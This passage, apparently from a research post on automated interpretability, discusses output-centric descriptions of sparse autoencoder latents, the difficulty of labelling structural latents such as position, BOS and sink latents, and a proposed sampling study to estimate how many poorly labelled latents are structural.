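*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) describes a latent by its effect on the model's output. Its VocabProj method uses the tokens that the latent's direction promotes, and its TokenChange method uses the tokens whose predictions change when the latent's activation changes. Adding these methods to excerpt-based labelling improved the descriptions. However, the evaluation of outputs was noisy, and the methods can only describe effects that correspond to tokens in the vocabulary.

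Paulo and colleagues instead let the model write text with and without a change to the latent, then ask whether the changed text makes the explanation $z$ more likely:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the change}) - \log p(z \mid \text{text without it})\big]$$

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, latents with lower fuzzing scores scored slightly higher on this test, on average. One latent made the model write words about reputation even though the texts where it fired had no simple pattern. Without this test, such latents would look unexplained.

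This approach could work for a sentence tracker. If increasing the latent makes sentences end sooner, the label can describe that effect. The approach is less promising for BOS and sink latents, whose main effects probably pass through attention to many later tokens. The words their directions promote may be irrelevant, as they seem to be for latent 14186. A change at BOS could also disrupt the whole text, and the label would then describe how a damaged model behaves.

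#### Add a structural category

Catalogues should let an entry label a latent as structural and give the evidence. The entry for the invented latent might read, "This structural latent tracks position in context. It fires on the first four tokens of all 5,000 contexts tested and never later. Its detection score is 50% without positions and 100% with them." Readers could then search for structural latents, or exclude them when looking for topics.

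Placing a latent in this category should require a positive test as well as a low explanation score, because a latent can also score poorly when it responds to several unrelated things, when its concept is hard to describe or when the explainer makes a mistake. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, even latents from an SAE with random weights scored 0.54 on detection. Latents that score poorly but don't pass the positive test could have a separate value, "not yet explained".

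### How many unlabelled latents are structural?

No one seems to have published a count of how many unlabelled latents are structural. Labelling programs nearly always produce some text, so an "unlabelled" latent is often one whose label scores close to chance.

Position latents made up about 0.2% of all latents in the GPT-2 SAE, and BOS latents made up about 0.4% of all latents in Delisle and Tan's Llama 3.1 SAE. Structural latents could be a much larger share of the latents with poor labels, because excerpts don't show what structural latents respond to. Paulo and colleagues found lower scores in the earliest layers of Gemma 2 9B. Sentence and paragraph trackers are also most common in the earliest layers of Gemma 2 2B, but nobody has shown a causal link.

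Estimating how many latents are structural wouldn't take much work. Someone could draw 500 latents at random from those with detection scores below 0.6, then apply the position, BOS and sink tests to each. If 5% were structural, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. A second sample should come from latents with higher scores, since the first would miss any structural latent whose label, such as "legal text", happened to score well.
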